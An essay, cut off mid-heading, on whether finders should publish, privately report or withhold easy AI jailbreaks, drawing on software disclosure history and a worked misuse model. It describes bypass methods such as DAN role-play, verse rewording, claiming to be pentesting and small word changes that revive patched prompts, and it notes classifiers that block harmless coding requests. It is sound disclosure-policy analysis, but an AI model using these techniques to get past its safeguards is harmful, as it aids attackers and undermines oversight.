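# Whether to publish, report or withhold AI jailbreaks that anyone could find

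## What counts as an easy jailbreak, and what its finder can do with it

An AI jailbreak, or bypass, is an input that gets a model to do something its developer built safeguards to prevent. The safeguards include training, filters, access rules and monitoring. Some jailbreaks take specialists months to find, but a user can find others just by rewording a refused request. Either finder can publish the jailbreak, report it to the developer or tell nobody. Keeping an easy jailbreak secret protects less because anyone could stumble on the same wording, and publishing it may add less too. Researchers and developers have no settled practice for such cases.

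### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude first learns patterns from an enormous amount of text. At that stage, a user can coax it into explaining, for instance, how to buy illegal firearms online. The developer therefore trains it further on thousands of requests it should refuse, so that it learns to recognise other forbidden requests. A May 2026 article for general readers in The Indian Express called this method only partly effective.

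The second layer consists of classifiers, separate AI systems that block requests or answers they classify as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design in which one classifier reads the user's input and another reads the answer as the model produces it. The input classifier also catches attempts to evade the output classifier. In a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the classifier reads each answer together with the surrounding conversation, because a user can get the model to disguise a harmful answer so that it looks harmless on its own.

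The last step is monitoring, in which companies review past use of their models for signs of abuse and ban the accounts responsible. Anthropic found this way that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies.

Developers combine these layers because each one misses some attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results for what seems to be the trained refusals alone. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but about one request in twelve still gets through.

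*Jailbroken* (2023) offered two explanations, still used by researchers, for why rewording a request can get past a model's safety training even when the model understands both versions. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and a request can appeal so strongly to helpfulness that it overrides the safety training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a stated educational or research purpose as an example. The second is mismatched generalisation. The model learned language from vast amounts of data and refusal from comparatively little, so it can understand a request in a form that its safety training never covered. A result from Italy fits this explanation well. Researchers there got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by putting requests into verse, and Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers,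 told reporters that nearly any other change of style would work.

### Easy to find, easy to repeat, already public

A trivially reproducible jailbreak is a bypass that an ordinary user could find by chance or repeat at once, without special skill or tools. Being easy to find and being easy to repeat are different properties, and people often confuse both with a third, that the technique is already public. A jailbreak can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose, for example, that a bookshop runs a chatbot that must never reveal how a detective novel ends.

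When customers misspell a title, the chatbot occasionally reveals the ending it is supposed to withhold. Dozens of customers stumble on this bypass every week, so it is easy to find, though nobody has written about it. Repeating it is hard because it depends on chance variation in the chatbot's answers, and the same misspelling usually gets a refusal.

Now suppose a student runs a search program for three weeks and finds a string of forty unrelated words that produces the ending every time it is pasted in front of a question. A child could repeat this, but no customer would type the string by accident, and the student has told no one.

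Finally, a hobbyist posts a long guide to persuading the chatbot to comply. The method takes two hours of patient conversation and good judgement at every turn, so hardly anyone can make it work, even though it is public.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, from July 2026, scores "ease of weaponization", the effort needed to get from knowing a technique to a working attack, separately from "discoverability", how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. Under discoverability, a technique that is already public gets the same full score as one so easy to find that it might as well be public. That is defensible for rating danger, since an attacker can get hold of either, but the difference matters to the finder. There is no secret to keep if the technique is already circulating, but if it is merely easy to find, the developer may not have heard of it yet, and a post would still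 bring it to people who had never gone looking.

A public jailbreak may also stop working in its published form. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, drawing most of their techniques from papers, code repositories and forums. They rewrote the prompts because they expected developers to have patched the exact versions that were widely circulated. The underlying mechanism carried over to the new wording.

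*Do Anything Now*, an older study by Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), supports this. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, the researchers retested jailbreak prompts they had collected online, and about 71% of them worked less than a tenth of the time. But when the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%. A public prompt that has stopped working may therefore need only a small edit to work again.

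### Narrow, universal and accidental bypasses

How easy a jailbreak is to find does not indicate how much it unlocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of jailbreak. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them. Timm and colleagues count a technique as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of five fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber).

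On some models, even easy bypasses can be broad. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of simple techniques and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, made by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated that finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The same search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or for GPT-5.6 Sol. So it makes little sense to call a technique easy without saying on which model.

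A model with a clean result may still have a universal jailbreak. The tests left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's replies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. (Gleave heads FAR.AI and co-authored the leaderboard.) Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant. Narrow bypasses can also have large consequences. A report of one led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release.

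All of this assumes that the finder knows a safeguard has failed. That is often doubtful with easy bypasses, because an honest user might choose the same wording. Penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a client's network with permission, is the clearest case. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 trials in which four models received offensive security tasks with the standard statement that the test was authorised. None of the models refused on grounds of content, and the study treats the statement as normal professional framing, not a jailbreak. Yet when the security firm LayerX found in spring 2026 that Claude would attack a network once the user claimed to be "pentesting" it, the firm reported this to Anthropic as a loophole. The loophole was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped some attackers, but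 might equally have stopped companies from testing their own defences.

An earlier draft of the 400-trial study reported a 42% refusal rate for one Claude model, but an audit showed that all 91 supposed refusals were capacity failures on Anthropic's servers. Researchers who were counting refusals mistook an overloaded server for a safeguard, so an ordinary user can hardly be sure what an answer or a silence means.

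The safety margin makes the border even harder to see. A programmer whose harmless request hits a filter will naturally rephrase it. If the second version goes through, Anthropic would class that as a minor jailbreak, but to the programmer it looks like clearing up a misunderstanding. Nothing on the screen suggests reporting it, and the incident may not be worth reporting.

### Publish, report or withhold

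A finder who does recognise a bypass has three basic choices. The first is to publish every detail immediately, which is called full disclosure and for jailbreaks usually means a post on the social network X. The second is to report it privately to the developer, who can then attempt a fix. The third is to tell nobody. Some finders withhold a jailbreak because they fear a ban or a lawsuit. Others, The Indian Express reports, keep it secret so they can use it before companies close it.

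A finder can also combine publishing, reporting and withholding in several ways. In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the jailbreak privately first and publishes it after a fix or on an agreed date. The period of silence in between is called the embargo. A finder can also publish the result but withhold the method.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit agency, took that course in a report released in November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, GAO investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and obtained usable information for an attack from each in under 12 hours. The report names the four products but leaves out the prompts, the bypass methods and which product received which scenario. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in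 test* adds that the developers did not know about the tests while they were going on, though GAO later discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. Without the prompts and methods, outsiders cannot check how much skill the bypasses took. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance.

Timm and colleagues instead printed abridged transcripts and sent the full ones privately to the affected companies. Shen and colleagues faced an easier decision because their prompts were already on public websites. They released the collection and notified five organisations, including OpenAI. One had acknowledged the message by the time they submitted the paper.

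A finder who reports a jailbreak privately can also end up withholding it unintentionally. Some companies accept reports only from people who sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to speak about what they found. If the NDA has no end date, the public never learns of the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this requirement pushes people towards publishing on X, and they write that many jailbreakers do so.

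### How the sharing began

At first, people who found jailbreaks tended to publish them. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and Shen and colleagues found jailbreak prompts on Reddit and the chat service Discord dating from that December. Many were role-plays. Kumari's *Explained* cites the best-known one, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which tries to get ChatGPT to ignore its safety rules. A Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where users uploaded prompts and voted them up or down according to whether they worked, with the most popular listed first.

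Over the year to December 2023, Shen and colleagues gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 803 user accounts. Most of the accounts, 632, shared a jailbreak only once, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The prompts averaged 555 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Anyone could copy and paste much of this material, but a user would not hit on it by accident. Developers did not always respond quickly to public jailbreaks. Five of the prompts succeeded 95% of the time against the two ChatGPT models of the day, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

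By 2025 more than 30 researchers had proposed a common scheme for reporting AI flaws. Its lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, called the existing situation "a little bit of the Wild West". In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, he complains that some people posted their methods on X, which left models and users exposed. Others told only one company about a flaw that might affect many, or kept quiet because they feared a ban or prosecution for breaking the terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave made much the same complaints in August 2026.

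### Who has a stake

Misuse could harm users, but stricter filters can also flag their legitimate requests. When Anthropic trained a new classifier in June 2026 to block one reported bypass of Fable 5, it accepted that the classifier would flag more innocent requests during routine coding and debugging.

Finders want credit, sometimes payment, and some assurance that the developer will not ban or sue them for looking. Developers want to hear of a flaw before anyone else. They also have reasons to play it down, because a successful jailbreak embarrasses a company that has advertised its safeguards, and a written record that the company knew of the risk could help someone sue it. Governments want to know how exposed the public is but, as Anthropic points out, they have had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak calls for action.

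Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. But if one model refuses a request, an attacker can try a less guarded model or download an open-weight one. An open-weight model's parameters are available to anyone, and its developer cannot fix the copies people have downloaded. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told reporters in spring 2026 that stripping the guardrails from such a model had been very complicated a year earlier, but "now you can just do it from your phone."

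## What software security learned about disclosure, and where AI models differ

People who find flaws in software have had to choose whether to publish, report or withhold their findings since the 1980s, and most of the terms in the jailbreak debate come from them. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit, the vendor is the company that makes the software, and a patch is the repair. The people who find flaws eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, which governments now require many organisations to practise. Coordinated disclosure depends on some facts about software that are only partly true of AI models.

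### From secrecy to deadlines

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet and overloaded thousands of computers. Nobody had the job of coordinating a response, so the US Defense Department's research agency paid for a standing team at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Anyone who found a flaw could report it there privately. CERT/CC passed the report to the vendor and published a warning once a patch was ready. It gave vendors no deadline, and critics complained that they left known flaws unpatched for months or years.

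Some of those critics began to publish instead. From 1993 the mailing list Bugtraq carried full details of flaws, often with an exploit (code that carries out the attack). Its supporters argued that attackers were already trading flaws among themselves, so secrecy mostly kept defenders from learning about them. Vendors objected that the list gave attacks to people who could never have built them on their own. Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" in 2001. In 2005 Cisco sued Michael Lynn, a researcher who had resigned from his job to give a talk about a flaw in Cisco's routers.

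The compromise was to set a deadline for publication. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after a report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days in 2014, and many researchers now treat that as the default. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors should receive reports and publish warnings, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how they should investigate and repair flaws. Laws now require some organizations to have a disclosure process. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists US civilian agencies, American makers of medical devices and software manufacturers in the EU among them.

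### What each step is for

Suppose a researcher finds that a malicious web page can read the passwords saved in a browser. She tells only the vendor and sets a date on which she will publish. The vendor's programmers can then write and test a patch while attackers remain unaware of the flaw. Without the date, the vendor might put off the work, because the repair costs it money while the stolen passwords belong to its customers. When she publishes on that date, users can install the patch or, if there is none, stop saving passwords in the browser, and other browser makers can check their own code for the same mistake.

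The sequence can fail at any of these points. If attackers find the flaw on their own during the embargo, keeping it secret protects nobody. If the vendor cannot repair it, the deadline only delays the harm. If users can't act on the news, publication mainly informs attackers. Researchers have gathered data on how vendors react to publication and how often two people find the same flaw.

### Whether publication speeds up repairs

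In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to test whether vendors patch sooner when a flaw becomes public before a patch exists. Publication made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and instant publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC was handling, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts and supplied a useful analysis of each flaw.

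These figures leave out what attackers do in the meantime. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports their finding that releasing an exploit before a patch did not create any urgency among companies to fix the problem. Bellis, in *How security teams can prevent a 47-day patching handicap*, puts the attackers' head start in such cases at 47 days. (Bellis works for Kenna, and he adds that such cases are rare.)

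The two results are compatible because Arora and colleagues measured how fast vendors write patches once information about a flaw is out, while Kenna and Cyentia studied the security of corporate networks once a working exploit is out. Kenna and Cyentia's sample contained only flaws that attackers did use, so it cannot show how often early publication does no damage. My best reading is that vendors patch faster when information about a flaw is published, but that publishing a working exploit mostly helps attackers.

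For software, this supports announcing a flaw while withholding the exploit code. That is harder with an easy jailbreak, because a one-sentence description can be all an attacker needs.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 vulnerability records for the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. Most of the flaws were of high or critical severity, and a flaw counted as rediscovered if two separate parties had reported it. For example, a member of the Chrome community found a flaw in the browser on 3 February 2011, and someone at Microsoft found it independently eleven days later. Overall, 12.7% of the flaws were rediscovered. The rate ranged from 2 of 57 flaws in OpenSSL (3.5%) to 195 of 1,798 in Chrome (10.8%) and 77 of 352 in Android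 (21.9%).

Herr and Schneier's first version, in July 2017, gave higher rates for the two browsers, but they soon acknowledged two mistakes (*What You See Is What You Get*, 2017). Google's automatic testing system had filed some of the Chrome duplicates twice, and in other cases one person had reported the same flaw again, so neither kind was an independent discovery.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found a much lower figure that year when they studied a private collection of zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before the vendor knows about them. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the risk of independent discovery was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years. The Intercept (2017) reports that about a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter a decade or more,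 and that severe flaws were no shorter-lived than minor ones.

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what each team could count. Herr and colleagues saw only flaws that people reported to vendors, and their count stopped when a patch came out, because people have little reason to report a flaw that is already public. That cut-off may partly explain why more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Ablon and Bogart saw a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, so they would have missed any rival who found it and kept it secret. Their source is also anonymous, as Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* points out, and a group that wants its exploits to last has reason to collect obscure flaws.

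Neither team studied jailbreaks, and most of the flaws they studied take skill to find. A flaw is much more likely to be found during the embargo if many more people could find it. If *n* people each have an independent chance *q* of finding it in that time, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a hundred specialists with a 0.1% chance each, that is 9.5%, close to the rate for Chrome. For ten million chatbot users with a one-in-a-million chance each, it is more than 99.99%. These inputs are invented, but popular chatbots do have that many users, and rewording a request takes no training.

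A long embargo on an easy jailbreak therefore does little to keep it secret, but a public post could still do harm. In the invented example, about ten users stumble on the bypass, and most of them may not care or even notice, whereas a popular post could reach thousands of people who want it.

### A bypass has no faulty line

The browser in the earlier example has a mistake in its code. A programmer can add the missing check so that the malicious page can no longer read the passwords. The bookshop chatbot that sometimes gives away the ending of a detective novel has no equivalent line of code to fix. Its behaviour comes from its training data, and it may refuse a question one time and give away the ending the next time it is asked.

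Cattell and colleagues point out that a user who reports one message missed by a spam filter tells the vendor very little, because everyone expects the filter to miss some. Even thousands of examples may lead only to a routine update. A repeatable way of getting past the filter, however, is worth reporting. Some outputs are also so bad that a developer will not accept even one. A jailbreak report therefore needs more than a screenshot, since the developer has to know how often the bypass works, on which version and on what range of requests.

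All this calls for more openness with the developer and, to some extent, with the public. Companies change their models, users can't see which version they are using, and once a jailbreak is fixed, nobody outside the company can reproduce it. A dated public record of what failed, and how often, would preserve the evidence, and it need not include the jailbreak's wording.

### Fixes that cover too little or too much

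In *Securing AI*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) warned security teams to expect slow and imperfect repairs. Their main example is a competition to protect image classifiers, systems that label pictures, against slightly altered images. The winning entry needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Altered images still fooled it more than half the time. A defence against one attack can also make another easier. For example, a system that gets better at spotting hidden tanks may start to see tanks where there are none. Sometimes developers decide a repair is not worth the money, as OpenAI did when it found a bug in GPT-3 and retraining would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

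These examples are old, and developers no longer have to retrain a whole chat model to fix each bypass. They can retrain a classifier instead, and because the model runs on the company's servers, every user gets the new version at once. In this respect a chat model is easier to fix than a browser, which stays vulnerable on each computer until the owner installs the update.

Deciding how much to block is difficult. A classifier that recognises only the reported wording misses similar wordings, and Shen and colleagues showed how well changing a few words can make a blocked prompt work again. A broader classifier catches more of those but also stops harmless requests, a drawback Anthropic accepted when it repaired Fable 5. Testing doesn't fully settle how much to block either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published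 defences against slightly altered inputs, nearly all of which had withstood their designers' own tests against tailored attacks.

A disclosure deadline works less well for jailbreaks than for software bugs. By day 90, a browser vendor can show that it has patched the bug, but a model developer can show that the reported prompt now fails, which is little evidence that similar prompts fail too. The deadline may even encourage the developer to block only the reported prompt, because that is quicker. The finder and the developer would therefore have to agree in advance on what counts as fixed, such as a maximum success rate across reworded prompts that the developer has not seen.

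The same difficulty is a reason both for and against openness. If similar wordings still work after the repair, the finder has a reason to withhold the method for longer than in software. But a rule of waiting for a complete fix could mean waiting forever. Lohn and Hoffman mention that the British government does not disclose vulnerabilities in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", reasoning that fixing one hole in it brings no security benefit. They argue that applying this reasoning to AI would leave users of many systems unaware of the risk. Both concerns are reasonable, and a finder can meet both by announcing the weakness and keeping the working prompt private.

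### Who can act on the news

When a researcher publishes a browser flaw, the browser's users are the ones in danger, and they can act to protect themselves. With a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker, and the victim may be someone who has never opened the chatbot. Neither can repair the model. Publishing a jailbreak therefore does much less to protect people, which is a strong reason to publish less of the method.

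Even without a patch, a company that has built a customer service tool on a model can add its own filter, limit what the tool may do or move to another model. Lohn and Hoffman want disclosures to address such users as well as vendors, and to include more about reducing the risk when no patch exists. To take these steps, a company mostly needs to know what kind of request gets past the model's safeguards and how serious the results are.

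Lohn and Hoffman go further and recommend publishing more working exploits. Their reason is that many AI systems adapt to their users, so a security team may need to run the attack to learn whether its own copy is vulnerable. They considered publishing exploits fairly safe because attacks on AI tended to fail outside the laboratory. A pattern painted on a missile launcher, for example, must fool the camera from every angle and in every light. That argument was sensible for image recognition in 2022, but it applies poorly to an easy jailbreak, which is plain language typed into the same product it was tested on.

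Open-weight models reverse some of this, because a private report can improve only the next release, not the copies already downloaded. Lohn and Hoffman compare AI systems that nobody will patch with the old Windows XP machines that left Britain's National Health Service exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017. The comparison fits downloaded models especially well, because an embargo cannot protect them and an attacker with a copy can remove the safeguards without a jailbreak. This favours openness about techniques that work only on open-weight models. If a technique also works on a company's hosted model, the finder still has that model to protect.

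### Whether harmful text is a vulnerability

Software researchers can look up a flaw in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which gives each flaw a number that vendors and users everywhere recognise. The CVE definition, as Cattell and colleagues quote it, requires a weakness that, when exploited, has a "negative impact on the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a component. This means an attacker can read data or change something without permission, or stop the system from working.

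Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a weapon. It has leaked no customer data, its files are unchanged and the service is running normally. One could argue that the attacker has compromised the integrity of the safeguards, but the serious harm is to people outside the system. Cattell and colleagues could name only two entries in the catalogue for machine-learning systems of this general kind, and one of those involved an attacker running code on a computer, which is a traditional security problem.

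The definition affects where a report ends up. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's vulnerability programme sends content violations to separate channels. Someone who finds a jailbreak and follows the software rules exactly may therefore report it to a security team that doesn't consider harmful text its responsibility. This is a reason for a wider definition and for companies to be more open about which reports they accept, but it doesn't affect whether the prompt should be published.

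### The case for coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose replacing the term "vulnerability" with "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. The developer would define both in the model card, the document that describes a model. Intent covers what the system is for and how well it should perform. Scope covers the system's limits, including known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix within the next year.

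A finder would submit one or more inputs and the outputs that the model should not have produced. The developer would check that the examples support the claim, then compare them with the card. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without making it public, for example to see whether the finder had picked unrepresentative cases. After a repair, an automatic test would keep running the examples against later versions, because an update can bring an old problem back.

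The panel is the most useful part of this proposal for jailbreaks. Cattell and colleagues write that when a vendor rejects a report of a software flaw, the finder can only go public and campaign for recognition. With an easy jailbreak, going public may mean posting a prompt that anyone can copy. An appeal to the panel would let the finder prove the report is valid without publishing the prompt. Cattell and colleagues expect finders and developers to settle most cases themselves, so the panel should have few to hear.

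The system's weak spot is that each developer writes its own model card, and could shrink the list of reportable flaws by promising little. One of the paper's sample scope statements rules out a whole class of attacks because the language model it describes has no protections. A well-known, easy bypass would be an obvious candidate for a list of problems that the developer doesn't plan to fix. Cattell and colleagues partly guard against this with a "common use" clause, which would bring widespread uses of a model into scope even if the developer had never listed them. The panel could also recommend publication of a harmful flaw that still fell outside the scope. They planned to try the system at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, but an exercise with a cooperative vendor is an easier test than a dispute with a company that wants a report dropped.

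### How much of the old model needs changing

In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, Dempsey and Grotto favour extending existing cybersecurity disclosure policies to AI. They also want federal cybersecurity programmes to explicitly address AI's particular weaknesses. This approach is practical because security teams already know the procedures, and a new institution for AI flaws would take years to earn the trust that CERT/CC has.

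Software also offers precedents for most of the awkward cases. Fixes for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, took a long time and made machines run more slowly. Researchers report flaws in online services even though users cannot patch those services. Software researchers also do not always follow the disclosure sequence. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found in *An empirical study on vulnerability disclosure management of open source software systems* that people discuss many flaws on public platforms before anyone formally discloses them. Lohn and Hoffman concede that each of the differences they describe has exceptions.

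Coordinated disclosure has worked for a chat model at least once. In 2023 researchers from Google and several universities found that a simple prompt could make ChatGPT repeat parts of its training data. They told OpenAI, waited the standard 90 days and then published. Almost anyone could have repeated the attack, so coordinated disclosure is possible even when an attack is easy. But leaking data is a breach of confidentiality, which fits the traditional definition of a security vulnerability far better than giving harmful advice does.

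On the other side, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, drawing on a later CSET report, warns companies against reusing their cybersecurity policies for AI without substantial rethinking. The disagreement is fairly narrow, since hardly anyone objects to a private report followed by publication on an agreed date, and the precedents suggest this practice can stay. The definition of a reportable flaw and the test for a finished repair need real changes. The 90-day default also needs a new justification for easy jailbreaks. For software flaws, vendors needed much of that time to build and distribute patches, and researchers could usually expect the flaw to stay secret in the meantime.

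## Does publishing an easy bypass help attackers?

The case for publishing an easy jailbreak starts from the idea that attackers gain almost nothing from it. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who wants the bypass can find it.
2. Whatever the bypass yields, an attacker could get elsewhere.
3. So publication adds little harm.
4. Publication warns users and presses the developer to fix the flaw.
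5. So the finder should publish.

The argument concerns marginal uplift, meaning what the published bypass lets an attacker do that other available tools did not. It can hold for some jailbreaks but not others. A lot also depends on what the finder would do instead, because publication may seem better than silence but worse than a private report.

Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026), of the security company Adversa AI, rely on a version of this argument in *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, which describes a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They argue that any user who can write a prompt can carry out the attack, so concealing the method would bring "limited security benefit", while publishing it lets researchers and developers prepare defences. They still gave OpenAI the full technical details before publishing and removed the harmful parts of the printed examples.

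Polyakov and Kuznetsov's reasoning overlooks that many people may be able to carry out an attack that few of them would have thought of. Anyone could paste the student's forty-word string into the bookshop chatbot, for example, yet the student's silence protects the novel's ending very well. Polyakov and Kuznetsov's attack is somewhat similar, because they put a lot of work into finding out which conditions make it succeed and which make no difference, and their readers get those answers without doing that work. Secrecy would probably have delayed attackers for longer than Polyakov and Kuznetsov acknowledge, although nobody can say how much longer, since someone else might have had the same idea.

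### Who gains from a publication

A similar dispute arose in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the release of its larger GPT-2 models, early text generators, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that an attacker could easily do the same. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought such arguments relied too heavily on ideas from software security. They listed the factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders.

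How much publication helps attackers depends a lot on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing of it from one another ("counterfactual possession"). It also depends on whether they would read and understand the publication, and whether it contains everything they need. Publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone.

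If a jailbreak is easy to find, few people could use it but not find it themselves, because rewording a request takes hardly more skill than pasting one. For the student's string, that group includes nearly everyone who can use a keyboard. The argument for publishing is therefore much stronger for jailbreaks that are easy to find than for those that are only easy to repeat.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many more people would start working on it if it were published, whether a good solution exists and how hard that solution would be to spread. One of their examples is a researcher who in 2003 published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's system of locks, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. A hosted chat model is much easier to repair, though a fix may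 miss similarly worded jailbreaks.

The case for publishing an easy bypass is weaker if defenders already know about it. If anyone can find the bypass, the developer's own testers can too, and they learn nothing new from a public warning. Publication then helps only by putting pressure on a developer that knows about the flaw and has not fixed it. Claude's "pentesting" loophole, for example, was still open weeks after LayerX reported it. But pressure is a narrower benefit than warning, and it depends on the developer caring about the publicity.

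Shevlane and Dafoe also reject two common excuses for publishing: that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and that one more paper adds little to what is already public. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good test for easy jailbreaks, because each contribution is small and it is most tempting then to think that publishing won't matter. One post about one rewording may well be harmless, but if every finder published for that reason, attackers would have an up-to-date catalogue of what works on which model.

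They tentatively conclude that publication does net harm to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They were thinking mainly of attacks that exploit social habits, such as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone, and no company can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Developers can do more about jailbreaks, so this pessimism only partly applies to them.

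### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that several people who want to misuse a chatbot are all looking for the same bypass. The time each person takes to find it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* days, which means that their chance of finding it on any given day is the same however long they have been looking. Anyone who finds it misuses the chatbot every day until the developer fixes the bypass on day *F*.

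By day *t*, a misuser has found the bypass with probability 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*). Adding up this probability over the whole period before the fix gives the average number of days of misuse per person:

*F* − *m*(1 − e^(−*F*/*m*))

If the finder publishes, every misuser knows the bypass from the start and the average is simply *F*.

Suppose a developer who hears nothing fixes the bypass on day 30, while one who reads a post or receives a private report fixes it by day 10. Misusers take one day on average to find the easy bypass and 300 days to find the hard one. The table gives the days of misuse per person.

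| What the finder does | Day of the fix | Easy bypass | Hard bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent | 30 | 29 | 1.5 |
| Publishes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reports privately | 10 | 9 | 0.2 |

With the easy bypass, fixing the flaw 20 days sooner prevents 20 days of misuse per person, and keeping it secret for the remaining ten days prevents only one more. So for easy flaws, the developer's speed matters far more than secrecy. With the hard bypass, secrecy prevents most of the misuse, and publication raises misuse from 1.5 days to 10 even though it speeds up the fix.

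Publishing a bypass can be better than staying silent even when the bypass isn't trivial to find. On these assumptions, the two options are equally good when misusers need about 34 days on average to find it.

Publication may also fail to speed up the fix. In that case, the fix comes on day 30 either way, and publishing the easy bypass gives each person 30 days to misuse it instead of 29. The difference is one day, so the claim that publication "adds little harm" holds up so far.

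A private report does best in both columns, but only because the example assumes that the developer acts on it as quickly as on a public post. That assumption probably favors private reporting, since Arora and colleagues found that publication made software vendors patch sooner. If the developer would take more than 11 days to act on a private report of the easy bypass, publication does better. A finder who knows that a company usually answers within a week should therefore report privately, while one who has waited a month for a reply has a real argument for going public.

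The example also has a complete fix, which real jailbreaks often don't get. People who learned a technique from a post can try new wordings after the original stops working, so some of the harm from publication may outlast the fix.

### When a post attracts newcomers

The table leaves out people who would never have looked for the bypass but try it after seeing a post. With 100 misusers and the easy bypass, silence leads to 2,900 days of misuse in total. Publication leads to 1,000 days, plus ten for each newcomer, so it results in less misuse than silence if it draws in fewer than 190 newcomers.

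A single post could use up that margin. If it reached 12,800 people, the number who joined Reddit's ChatGPT jailbreaking forum, it would do so once about 1.5% of them misused the bypass. Most people who read about jailbreaks are presumably curious or want to write rude stories, so the true share could be much lower, though it depends heavily on what the bypass unlocks.

Publication leads to more misuse than a private report even before any newcomers arrive, at 1,000 days compared with 900. If 50 newcomers arrive, publication is the better choice only if the developer would have taken more than 16 days to deal with the private report. The argument for publishing easy bypasses is mostly an argument against staying silent, and it gives little reason to publish if the finder can get a prompt answer from the developer.

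### "Could find" is not "has found"

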